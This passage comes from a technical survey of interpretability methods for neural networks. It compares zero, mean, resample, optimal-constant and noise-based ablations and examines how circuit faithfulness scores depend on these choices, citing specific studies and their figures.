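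Another approach is to learn what natural activations look like and correct the altered ones. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model on a billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic samples in many small steps. To repair an altered activation, they mix it half and half with Gaussian noise, and the diffusion model then removes the noise in 20 steps. The mixing step is the same as in the bottleneck methods, but the network under study receives only the cleaned-up activation, never the noisy mixture.

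They compared generated and real activations using the Fréchet distance, which depends on both means and correlations and so reflects the errors in matched noise. For the Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the distance from real activations was 0.53 for generated activations and 1.99 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, while two sets of real activations were 0.22 apart. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the corresponding distances were 5.93, 6.91 and 2.60, so the larger model's activations were harder to imitate. They also used the repair in steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to push its output towards a topic or tone. At the same steering strength, the text was more fluent with the repair.

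Related work in 2026 has mostly had the same purpose. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the curved surface that natural activations lie on, without labels, and steers along it. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) applies Luo and colleagues' method to models of protein sequences. With enough steps, its samples match real activations in the two directions of greatest variation. This is encouraging, but the comparison leaves out most of the correlations. *MANCE* (2026) comes closest to ablation, because it erases a concept from an activation. It restricts the change to directions estimated from natural inputs, on the hypothesis that this preserves other concepts better than an unrestricted change with the same effect on the erased concept.

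Using a generative model for ablation would be harder than using it for steering. Luo and colleagues' model treats each token separately and covers one layer, so it can make a single activation look natural but can't make it consistent with the activations at other tokens and layers. It may also undo the ablation. The model reconstructs activations well because it can infer missing details from what remains, so if an experimenter removes one piece of information from an activation, the model may restore it from correlated entries.

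A generative model that took the other components into account would make this problem worse, because the value most consistent with them is the one the experimenter just removed. Researchers would have to specify which information the repair may use and which it must not restore. They already make that choice by hand when they pick a partner prompt for counterfactual patching, and a generative model would not make it for them.

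## Whether the methods pick out the same components

Different ablation methods could lead to the same conclusions even if they all put the model into slightly unnatural states. Two methods can rank components in the same order, select the same components for a circuit, or do the same damage when applied to a given set, but agreement on one of these doesn't guarantee agreement on the others. Removing a certain ten heads might ruin a model's accuracy under both zero and mean ablation, even if a search using either method would have chosen a different ten.

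### How the ablations rank single components

Li and Janson also used their ablations of GPT-2 small on IOI to compare how each method ranked the model's 156 components with the ranking from counterfactual patching. The partner prompts for patching replaced the names with other names chosen at random. A rank correlation of 1 means two methods rank the components in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

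| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching | Correlation between the logarithms of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 0.626 |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.831 |
| Resample | 0.828 | 0.826 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.833 | 0.847 |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 0.908 |

This table uses counterfactual patching as a reference point, but its ranking may not be correct. Li and Janson think patching may be the best of the older measures, because the patched value is seldom inconsistent with the rest of the run. However, they argue that using the optimal constant measures importance better. If they are right, a perfect measure would probably score below 1 in this table.

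Methods can also agree because they miss the same components. Of the methods compared here, only zero ablation can detect a head that gives the same output on every IOI-like prompt. This probably explains part of zero ablation's low correlation with the other methods, and that part isn't an error, because the model may need that output.

The choice between zero and mean ablation can affect how clearly a study distinguishes between components. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) examines attention heads that emerge when developers train models to reason, and measures how ablating them changes benchmark scores. In preliminary experiments, the practical versions of mean ablation often distinguished only weakly between groups of heads. The study therefore relies on zero ablation, and treats a large drop in scores only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely.

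Two methods can have a high rank correlation and still disagree about which components are most important. Suppose two rankings of 156 components are identical, except that the top ten in one have swapped places with the components ranked 61st to 70th. The two top tens share no components, yet the rank correlation is still 0.89, which is higher than the figure for mean ablation. Most components matter little for any one task, but rank correlation gives their order as much weight as the order of the few that matter a lot. The correlation between logarithms partly accounts for the size of the damage and gives nearly the same figures, which is reassuring, but the overlap between the top ten or twenty components would be more useful to someone looking for a circuit.

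Even two versions of zero ablation can pick out different heads as important. An attention layer computes its heads separately, joins their outputs end to end, and multiplies the result by a matrix that mixes them. Setting one head's section to zero before this multiplication removes that head, while setting the same section to zero afterwards removes a little of every head's contribution. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares the two versions on a copying task in a model with 144 heads. The correlation between their effects was 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

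The correct version ranked the heads consistently, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between the two halves of the data. The top five heads also had a larger effect on new data than matched control sets did (p = 0.001, about the lowest value that 1,000 random draws can produce). Some disagreements between published studies could therefore come from an error in a line of code rather than from the replacement value.

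### Removing the same set with zeros and with means

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani compared the damage from two ablations across five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a question about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of components with the highest EAP-IG scores. A task's circuit was the set of components in that top 10% for at least half of its prompts.

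They then removed each task's circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks, which gave 36 combinations per model and 180 in total. They did this once by substituting zeros and once by substituting averages over the corrupted prompts of the task being tested. The correlation between the two sets of accuracy drops was 0.97.

The high correlation between the results of zero and mean ablation may arise because both detect general damage to the model. If so, it is weak evidence that they agree on which components perform a particular task. Li and Subramani also found that removing a task's own circuit with zero ablation lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. With mean ablation, the gap was 1.6 points.

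The composition of the circuits makes this more likely. The addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and no attention heads. A model that loses nearly all its MLP blocks will probably fail at most tasks, whatever replaces them.

Circuits made of individual MLP neurons provide a better test because they are specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's neurons under zero ablation, and by 36.1 points more under mean ablation. The correlation between the accuracy drops under the two ablations was lower, at 0.86, but still high. The gap between own-task and other-task damage, calculated for each model and task, had a correlation of 0.93 between the two ablations. So zero and mean ablation seem to give similar results for task-specific damage when there is some to measure. But EAP-IG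 had already chosen the components in both comparisons, so the experiment doesn't test whether searches based on zero and mean ablation would choose the same ones.

An older comparison more closely resembles the one between noise and ablation, because it weakens components instead of removing them. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, studied a small image classifier with 2,306 convolutional filters. They repeatedly removed a random tenth of the filters and recorded how the classifier's output changed on a given image. They then fitted a linear regression to 50,000 such trials to give each filter a score. The sum of the scores in any other set of filters predicted the effect of removing that set.

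They calculated the scores once by setting filters to zero and once by halving their activations. They describe the two sets of scores as highly similar, and the scores from halving also predicted what happened when they set filters to zero. If the output responded linearly to each filter, halving would do half the damage of zeroing, so the two sets of scores would be proportional. The result therefore suggests that the response was roughly linear over this range. Halving reduces the signal as much as a noise mixture at λ = 0.5 does, but adds no noise, so the result offers only limited support for expecting noise gates and ablation to agree. It also comes from a single network trained on small photographs.

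### Controls for size and position

Removing any large set of components hurts a model, so Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set from the rest of the model that had the same number of components and the same mix of attention heads and MLP blocks. They took the accuracy after removing the random set, subtracted the accuracy after removing the circuit, and divided the difference by the model's normal accuracy. Averaged over models and tasks, the result was 0.56 with zero ablation and 0.59 with mean ablation. Removing the circuits therefore did considerably more damage than removing the random sets, even though the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks.

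Such a control can't work for every circuit. Gemma's addition circuit contains 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, which leaves only two for a matching set. Any control must be smaller or contain more attention heads, and its milder effect could be due to that difference. The neuron circuits don't have this problem, because they take up a much smaller share of the model.

A random set of other components also doesn't control for where the circuit sits in the network. At some positions, any disturbance may do harm. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) separated this effect from the effect of losing what a block computes. They studied an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which pass information along a sequence by updating a running state. Replacing a block's output x with its mean x̄ is the same as adding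 x̄ − x to the residual stream. As a control, they added the same numbers at the same place but shuffled them among the entries of the vector, which keeps the size of the disturbance but removes its connection with what the block computed.

In the smallest of the three MambaVision models, mean ablation of a single block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average over 50,000 images. The shuffled disturbance lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. Averaged over the 12 blocks, the difference between the two methods had a 90% confidence interval of −0.044 to +0.016 points. The effect depended strongly on the block's position, though. Disturbances of about the same relative size lowered accuracy by 0.58 points at one block and 0.08 at another.

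Kousar and Zia also tried resample ablation, which ranked the 12 blocks almost exactly as mean ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The two ablations may agree mainly because they disturb the same fragile positions, rather than because they both find the blocks whose computations matter. The shuffled disturbance, which has no connection with those computations, still had a rank correlation of 0.83 with mean ablation.

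Resampling did more damage than substituting the mean at seven blocks and did not do significantly less at any. Kousar and Zia expected this, because a random activation is typically about √2 times as far from the original as the mean is. The same is true of the component that outputs 9 or 11, where resampling does twice the squared damage of substituting the mean.

MambaVision may be an unusual case because removing any one of its blocks does so little damage. In two classifiers that use only attention, the real ablation was worse than the shuffled one by up to 4.2 points (DeiT-Small) and 1.0 point (Swin-T). Kousar and Zia also divided the typical difference between real and shuffled damage by the typical real damage, and got 0.20 for the small MambaVision model and 0.24 for Swin-T, but 0.91 for DeiT-Small.

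The shuffled control has its own weakness, because shuffling can put large numbers into entries that are normally small. In DeiT-Small's first layer, shuffling caused a 10.1-point drop, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second control that kept each number in place but randomly flipped signs, and in MambaVision it gave nearly the same results. Language models also have outlying entries, so it would be wise to use both controls when applying this test to them.

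### Which components end up in the circuit

The methods agree much less on which components they select than on the resulting damage. Li and Subramani built circuits for the same models and tasks with both EAP-IG and RelP, two gradient-based approximations of counterfactual patching. The two methods' component scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Li and Subramani also measured the overlap between circuits, dividing the number of components in both by the number in either. The overlap between the two methods' circuits averaged 0.23, less than the 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

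Part of the disagreement comes from the kinds of components each method selects. EAP-IG's circuits in the two Gemma models were 93.5% and 98.5% MLP blocks, while RelP's included many more attention heads. Some of the disagreement may also come from the direction of patching rather than the quality of the approximations, because inserting clean values and inserting corrupted ones can reveal different components. Li and Subramani used RelP to estimate the effect of inserting clean values into a corrupted run, while EAP-IG averages gradients at several points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one.

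One also has to compare disagreement between methods with variation within a single method. For whole heads and MLP blocks, a median of 88.6% of the EAP-IG circuit for a single prompt belonged to the circuit for the task, compared with only 3.9% for individual neurons. Two neuron-level circuits found with the same method could therefore overlap little because the researchers chose different prompts.

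### Two components with the same information

Redundancy can lead accurate methods to pick out different components. In a toy circuit where either A or B is enough to produce the right output, corrupting one component at a time detects neither, while restoring one at a time detects both.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate. In an AND gate a later component needs both inputs, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes separately. They worked out what the common search methods would find for a gate with two inputs, A and B, and the table gives the results.

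| Method | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt one input at a time, or estimate this with gradients | Neither | Both |
| Restore one input at a time, or estimate this with gradients | Both | Neither |
| Corrupt inputs in sequence and leave out any that have no effect | One, depending on the order | Both |
| Restore inputs in sequence and leave out any that have no effect | Both | One, depending on the order |
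| Learn which edges to keep while corrupting the rest | One, depending on the starting values | Both |

All the methods find both inputs of an ADDER gate. For AND and OR gates, methods can return different lists of components even when each correctly measures the effect of its own intervention. A circuit needs only one input from each OR gate to reproduce the model's output, so a search that favors small circuits may leave out the other.

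Chen and colleagues tested these ideas in GPT-2 small by using both restoring and corrupting to search for edges. They classed an edge as part of an OR gate if only restoring found it, an AND gate if only corrupting found it, and an ADDER gate if both did. In the IOI circuit, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same known function, while the AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. This pattern would be expected if the OR gates consist of interchangeable copies.

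Chen and colleagues also checked the classes by removing one or two edges into the same component. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one, and for ADDER gates it did much more. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, but this is weaker evidence, because an edge counts as OR only if the corruption-based search did not select it. The classification also depends on where the two searches stop. If one circuit is much larger than the other, some ADDER edges will appear in only one of them and look like AND or OR edges. They therefore kept the two circuits about the same size, which reduces the problem but can't remove it. Real components may also overlap only partly, in which case none of the three labels fits well.

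To see how often the choice between redundant edges is arbitrary, they repeated each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. They compared ordinary searches, which only corrupt edges, with combined searches, which also restore them. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, pairs from the ordinary searches differed on more edges than pairs from the combined searches did: 89.6 more with learned masks, 21.8 more with ACDC and 4.7 more with EAP. Replacing one edge with another counts as two differences, so even the gap for learned masks is only about 45 replaced edges out of 1,000. Arbitrary choices between redundant edges therefore seem to be real but fairly limited, and they can't by themselves explain an overlap as low as 0.23.

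### What noise gates do with redundant components

Learned noise can also discard one of two redundant signals. The Per-Sample Bottleneck, for example, may do this when an image contains several copies of an object. Schulz and colleagues found that the method's heatmaps varied slightly between runs even when the image contained only one object.

But noise gates don't always favour keeping just one component. Suppose A and B always output the same value, either +1 or −1, and the next component adds the two outputs and uses the sign of the total. The gates replace whatever part of the signal they remove with noise of the same mean and variance.

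- If both gates are at 0.5, the total is the correct value, +1 or −1, plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.71. The sign is wrong about 8% of the time. Each component passes on 0.64 bits by the formula in the worked example, so the penalty is 1.28 bits.
- If A's gate is at 0.9 and B's is at 0, the noise from B is larger than the signal that remains. The sign is wrong about 19% of the time, and the penalty is 3.19 bits.

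Sharing the signal gives fewer errors at a lower penalty, so the optimiser should keep half of each. A search that replaces B with zero and penalises each edge would remove B, because A alone gives the right sign every time and keeping B only adds to the penalty. The results differ because noise in B interferes with A, while a constant zero doesn't. If the next component used B only when A was silent, noise in B would do much less harm, and the optimiser might well remove B.

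Sharing becomes a problem when IBCircuit keeps only the components with the highest gate values. Two redundant components at 0.5 rank below one unique component at 0.6, so both could fall below the cut-off even though the model needs at least one of them. Retraining the gates after each cut, or testing the selected circuit with and without the components just below the cut-off, would catch this.

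### Self-repair and removing groups

In an OR gate, both components send their signal on a normal run, whereas in self-repair a later component changes its behaviour after damage and makes up for some of what was lost. Researchers also call this the Hydra effect, and the Backup Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit are an example. Self-repair makes the removed component look less important than it is. It can also make two ablation methods give different results for the same component, as in the dropout example from *Causal scrubbing*, where zero ablation triggers the backup and resampling doesn't.

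Removing components as a group can reveal effects that backup components hide when each is removed alone. When Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks from the smallest MambaVision model, accuracy fell by 20.6 percentage points, about seven times the sum of the drops from removing each block alone. Removing the six Mamba blocks lowered it by 3.9 points, or 3.7 times the sum. Large disturbances can do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects even without any backup, so Kousar and Zia also applied shuffled disturbances to the same groups, using the same shuffle for every block in a stage of the network. These did only 2.5 times the summed damage of the single disturbances for the attention blocks and 1.6 times for the Mamba blocks. Most of the extra damage from the real ablations therefore seems to come from losing information that other blocks in the group could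 supply when only one was removed.

Pairs of blocks were less informative. Of the 66 possible pairs, nine did significantly more damage together than separately, and all nine consisted of two blocks of the same type. Kousar and Zia repeated the shuffled control on the four attention pairs with the strongest effects, and the control accounted for nearly all of the extra damage in three of them. Testing components in pairs may therefore miss compensation that is spread over a larger group.

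Nobody can test every possible group, but one can remove many components at a time and estimate each one's contribution from the results. Shah and colleagues calculated their scores this way, and those scores predicted the effects of new removals better than scores from removing filters one at a time. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a similar method, removing 75% of attention heads at once. Scores from removing more than half of the heads identified smaller sets that were equally faithful and complete, and the results changed little between proportions above half.

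These scores measure a component's importance in a badly damaged model, where its backups are often missing too. A component that matters little in a normal run can therefore receive a high score. This makes the scores useful for finding every component that can perform a function, but less useful for finding the ones the model normally relies on.

### No full comparison with learned noise

No published study appears to apply both learned noise and zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation to the same set of components and compare the results. The closest studies each omit an important part of this comparison. Li and Janson compared noise with a trained constant in causal tracing, but the noise was fixed in advance and added at the input. Bian and colleagues tested whether IBCircuit recovers heads that earlier researchers had found, but did not compare it with a set of ablations on the same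 heads. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) uses both an information-bottleneck method and ablation of directions inside attention heads, in models that rank search results.

The existing evidence suggests that all the methods would probably identify a component that carries unique information, varies from prompt to prompt and has a large effect. Noise gates and mean ablation should both miss components with a constant output. The methods are most likely to differ on redundant components and those with small effects, where causal tracing also gave different lists of heads depending on whether it used noise or swapped names.

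GPT-2 small on IOI would be a good place to start the comparison, because Li and Janson have already measured all 156 components with six replacements. The next step would be to train noise gates on the same components with several random seeds and values of β, then compare both the highest-ranked components and the full rankings. Repeated runs are needed because two runs of the same noise method may disagree with each other as much as either disagrees with ablation.

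## Which intervention supports a claim of faithfulness

Researchers can agree on which components belong to a circuit and still disagree about how faithful it is, because the score depends on how they remove the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, took three circuits from earlier studies and scored each of them in several reasonable ways. They count six choices in such an experiment:

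- how finely to divide the model
- whether to alter nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output
- which value to insert
- whether to alter every token position or only some
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, no two of which had made the same six choices.

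### Scoring the same circuit again

Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference between the two names. They described the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads with their averages. This leaves every connection between two circuit heads intact, including those the description omits. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, at the token positions in the original description, the median score was well above 100%, which means the circuit as described separates the two names more strongly than the full model does. Scores were lower with resampled values than with averages, though the difference was statistically significant only when whole heads were ablated. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores.

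The 87% also depends on how many prompts go into the averages. Wang and colleagues used around seven for each sentence template, and the score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues used more. This is probably because an average over seven prompts still contains traces of the particular names in them, which can interfere with the circuit. Unlike most of the other choices, this one has a right answer, because a larger sample gives a better estimate of the average the method calls for.

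A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how it is averaged across prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 6, and the circuit's are 3 and 4. Both average 3.5, so the circuit recovers 100%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first and then averaging gives (300% + 67%)/2, or about 183%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, which hides the circuit's error of 2 on each prompt. The second method gives too much weight to prompts on which the full model is nearly undecided, and Miller and colleagues found individual scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Averaging the absolute error on each prompt would avoid both problems.

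The docstring circuit predicts the next argument in a Python function's documentation, and was found in a four-layer, attention-only model. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak had tested it by patching whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit scored much better with average activations as replacements than with resampled ones, so Heimersheim and Janiak's confidence in their circuit might have depended on which they had tried. Scores fell when the circuit was restricted to the token positions in its description, which suggests that it also matters at other positions.

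The third circuit helps Pythia 2.8B recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When every component was set to its average, the model picked the right sport about a third of the time, which is chance. When every component was patched from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the model was never right, even with the circuit left intact. The fully patched model scores zero because the other athlete always plays a different sport. If that athlete's sport were chosen at random, the model would be right about a third of the time. The circuit was meant only to show where the model recalls the fact, so the low score doesn't refute the original claim.

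### The ablation as part of the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not by itself define the best circuit, because the ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. They demonstrate this with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of tiny transformers, so the algorithm is known exactly. One of these models computes, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. An edge from the input to an attention head supplies only the positions of the tokens, which are the same on every prompt. Setting that edge to zero destroys the positions, so the circuit must include the edge, whereas resampling it from another prompt supplies identical positions, so the circuit can leave the edge out.

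Conmy and colleagues defined the correct circuits for two Tracr models by zero ablation but searched for them by resampling. All three of their search algorithms seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuits by resampling and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges, all three recovered the circuits perfectly. Many of the apparent mistakes were therefore correct under resampling but had been judged against circuits defined by zero ablation.

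One reply is that the choice of ablation is no longer arbitrary once the question is precise. Asking how the model produces the behaviour from scratch calls for zero ablation. Ablating a circuit tests whether it is necessary, and ablating everything else tests whether it is sufficient. Miller and colleagues largely agree. For indirect object identification (IOI), they recommend zero ablation if the circuit includes the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if it only chooses between the names. Mean ablation suits the second case only if the means are computed from IOI prompts.

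Stating the question precisely settles most of the six choices, but not always the replacement value. Suppose the question is how the circuit behaves, on average, when the rest of the model carries no information about the prompt. Let f(x, y) be the output when the circuit has its normal values x and everything else has the values y. Resampling many times estimates the average of f(x, y), while mean ablation calculates f(x, average y). The two agree if f is linear in y, but in a real network they can differ greatly. Resampling fits this question better as defined, but it also adds information from other prompts that is false for the current one, which the person asking may not have wanted.

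### Showing that a part is not needed

One harmless replacement is enough to show that a model can do without a component's information about the prompt, provided the replacement carries none of that information. The optimal constant is the best choice, because Li and Janson proved that no total ablation does less damage on average. Damage from zeros, means or resampled values doesn't show that the model needs the information, since another value might have done no damage. Noise provides similar evidence for many components at once, but only if it replaces their signals completely. If counterfactual patching does no damage, the model doesn't need whatever differs between the two prompts, but it may still need what they share.

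If removing a component leaves the output unchanged, that does not show that the model doesn't use it, because a backup may have taken over. Components can also cancel each other out. Suppose one always adds 5 to a logit and another always subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing one, or half of one, changes the output.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits a network's weight matrices into simpler pieces and gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. Pieces are fully unimportant if removing any combination of them, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged. To enforce this, training multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1. A piece with g = 1 is never altered, while one with g = 0 can be removed, scaled down or left intact.

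The two cancelling components would fail this test, because the random numbers would almost never shrink them equally. Redundant components would fail it less often. Suppose either of two components is enough for the right answer, and each works as long as it keeps at least a fifth of its strength. If both have g = 0, they fail together in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the random draws. Removing either one alone would have suggested that neither matters, but these occasional errors lead training to mark at least one of them as important. Random draws could easily miss a failure that occurs only when ten components are weak at the same time.

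*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses this idea to decompose language models. A separate network predicts the importance of every piece at each token position, and training pushes these values as low as possible. An extra component for each matrix holds whatever the pieces leave out, so that they all add up to the original weights. Because the importance values depend on the input, the choice of which pieces to protect could in principle carry some information about the answer, as it does when the Per-Sample Bottleneck fits its noise to one image.

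### Showing that a circuit is enough

In a test of sufficiency, a good score is stronger evidence when the replacement values give the circuit less help. Zeros give none, but a circuit may fail under zeros only because it lacks a routine signal such as the token positions. Means and matched noise preserve routine signals. Fitted constants can also supply an answer that suits the whole task, such as "99" in Greater-Than. Values from a partner prompt supply what the two prompts share, but push the output towards the partner's answer where the prompts differ. A circuit that still gives the right answer has passed a demanding test for that one contrast. If it fails, it may still contain the right computation, because the partner's values can outweigh the circuit's effect on the output.

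It is also unclear how high a score has to be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single number with statistical tests. Three of them are deliberately strict:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should outscore the model about as often as the model outscores the circuit. They allow anything from 40% to 60%.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
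- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge. To estimate the effect of an irrelevant edge, they add a random path to the circuit and then delete one of the new edges.

Two Tracr circuits passed all three tests. The table gives results for four circuits from trained models. A p-value below 0.05 means the circuit failed the independence test.

| | Induction | IOI | Greater-Than | Docstring |
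|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which the circuit outscores the model | 3% | 24% | 7% | 10% |
| Independence (p-value) | 0.669 | 0.01 | below 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Minimality | Passed | Failed | Failed | Unclear |

No circuit from a trained model passed the equivalence test. The test counts how often a circuit outscores the model, not by how much, so a circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt fails badly, while one with large errors in both directions can pass. The result also depends on the ablation. In one of Miller and colleagues' set-ups, the IOI circuit had a larger logit difference than the model on more than half of the prompts.

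The docstring entry is unclear because Shi and colleagues contradict themselves. They write in the main text that the circuit passed the minimality test, but in an appendix they write that only the induction and Tracr circuits passed and that fewer than half of the docstring edges had a significant effect. The Greater-Than and IOI failures are easier to interpret, because Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

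A circuit passes the first two tests when the data do not show a difference or a dependence, so almost any circuit would pass if there were too few prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass. They also developed easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit of that size probably still lacks some essential edges.

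When Shi and colleagues tested whether a circuit was necessary, the result depended on the replacement values. Knocking out the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model when they used values from partner prompts, but not when they used zeros. Patching the entire model makes it behave as it would on the partner prompt, whereas patching only the circuit mixes signals from two prompts, and the output can be further from the original. They conclude that the damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit, especially with patched values.

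### Looking for the worst prompts

An average can hide prompts on which the circuit and the model behave quite differently. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured the KL divergence between circuit and model for a million prompt-partner pairs. They first matched prompts and partners as earlier studies had, so that an IOI partner mentioned the same place and object as its prompt, and then allowed any partner from the task.

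| Circuit | Partners | Average | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| IOI | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Greater-Than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If the model gave a name a probability of 1, a divergence of 8.83 would mean that the circuit gave that name a probability of about 1 in 7,000. The prompts with the largest divergences look ordinary. In one of these prompts, which has a matched partner, Jacob gives a necklace after spending time with Stephen. GPT-2 small correctly favours "Stephen", but the circuit strongly favours "Jacob".

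The rise from 0.59 to 5.15 on IOI is perhaps more informative than the worst case. In Wang and colleagues' explanation, the place and the object don't affect which name the model predicts, so changing them outside the circuit shouldn't matter much. In many of the worst cases, though, the circuit's top prediction was "them", which raises the KL divergence but need not change the logit difference between the two names.

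uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the IOI circuit did especially badly on prompts about kisses and necklaces, and they suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. However, the partner seems to matter as well. When they allowed any partner, the same one appeared in five of the ten worst IOI pairs, and another appeared in seven of the ten worst docstring pairs. Some of these failures may therefore come from an unusually disruptive set of replacement values instead of a gap in the circuit. Testing each of the bad prompts with many partners would help to separate the two.

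Sampling can't find the true worst case, but it can put an upper bound on how common bad cases are. By one paper's calculation, with 1,736 independent samples, the value that 99.5% of them fall below is an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 99% confidence. This guarantee covers only the kinds of prompts and partners in the sample, and the paper's IOI data had only eight objects.

### Showing what information a part carries

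Replacing a component's output with a constant or adding noise to it can show that the model needs some of the output's information about the prompt, but not which information. The damage from a constant is the same whether the model has lost the name, its position or both. A noise gate's score in bits gives an upper bound on how much information gets through, but doesn't identify that information.

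Patching in values from other inputs supports this claim better because the experimenter controls what changes. If a head carries the identity of the repeated name, patching in its value from an input that differs only in that name should change the answer in a predictable direction, and patching from an input that differs only in the place should not. The second prediction matters because a patch that damages the model in general could also shift the answer, but it would probably do so in both cases.

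Success still requires the inserted value to work through the model's usual route rather than a hidden pathway. The method also can't separate features that always change together.

A failed test of sufficiency can provide evidence against faithfulness. When the sports circuit was left intact but the activations in the rest of the model came from a prompt about another sport, the model always gave a wrong sport. Information about the sport must therefore also reach the output through edges outside the circuit, at least under these conditions.

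### Showing how the model computes the answer

The strongest claim is that the model normally reaches its answer by the steps in the explanation. This claim implies the weaker ones about sufficiency and information, but they can all be true even if it is false. For example, a model may have two complete routes to the answer and normally use one of them. A circuit containing only the other route would still pass a test of sufficiency.

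Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers should state what has to be true for their experiments to support such a claim. For activation patching, they list three assumptions:

- The circuit contains all the causal routes.
- Patching does not activate a dormant route.
- The score reflects the behaviour in question.

A high faithfulness score doesn't test the first two, and the IOI circuit's failure in the hardest completeness test casts doubt on the first.

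Lin and Liu checked ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed them in part. Five used a score to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions separately, and three did so partially. In a second audit of 30 papers, two coders again found no such section, and 19 to 26 papers used a score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

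The second audit is weak evidence because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue, so they could not have seen a section in the body of a paper. They also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (κ = 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The first audit used the main texts, but Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand and only one person coded them. Their argument doesn't depend on these counts, since the conclusion requires the assumptions whether or not other papers state them.

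Lin and Liu propose that authors say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions. They also propose that authors test each main assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. They concede that this could become boilerplate. It would probably be most useful where an assumption leads to a specific experiment, such as removing one route to see whether there is a second.

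Models with known circuits allow a more direct check. InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a set of small semi-synthetic transformers designed to contain specific circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ten of these models, keeping only the known circuits and resampling the rest of each model. The circuits gave the same answers as the full models at least 97.3% of the time.

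The results also show that matching a model's answers is not enough to identify its mechanism. On one task, the known circuit matched 97.8% of the answers, while circuits of the same size found by EAP-IG matched all of them. The trained model may use some edges outside its intended circuit, in which case the known circuit is an incomplete description.

Researchers also have to choose which edges to count as part of a known circuit. InterpBench specifies circuits by their nodes, and keeping a node means keeping all its outgoing edges. For one task, the benchmark's graph had 30 edges, but Geng and colleagues needed 587 to reproduce what the circuit does in InterpBench's test. A search that found exactly the 30 edges could look perfect or badly incomplete, depending on which set of edges the researcher used as the answer.

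### Scoring a circuit with the intervention that found it

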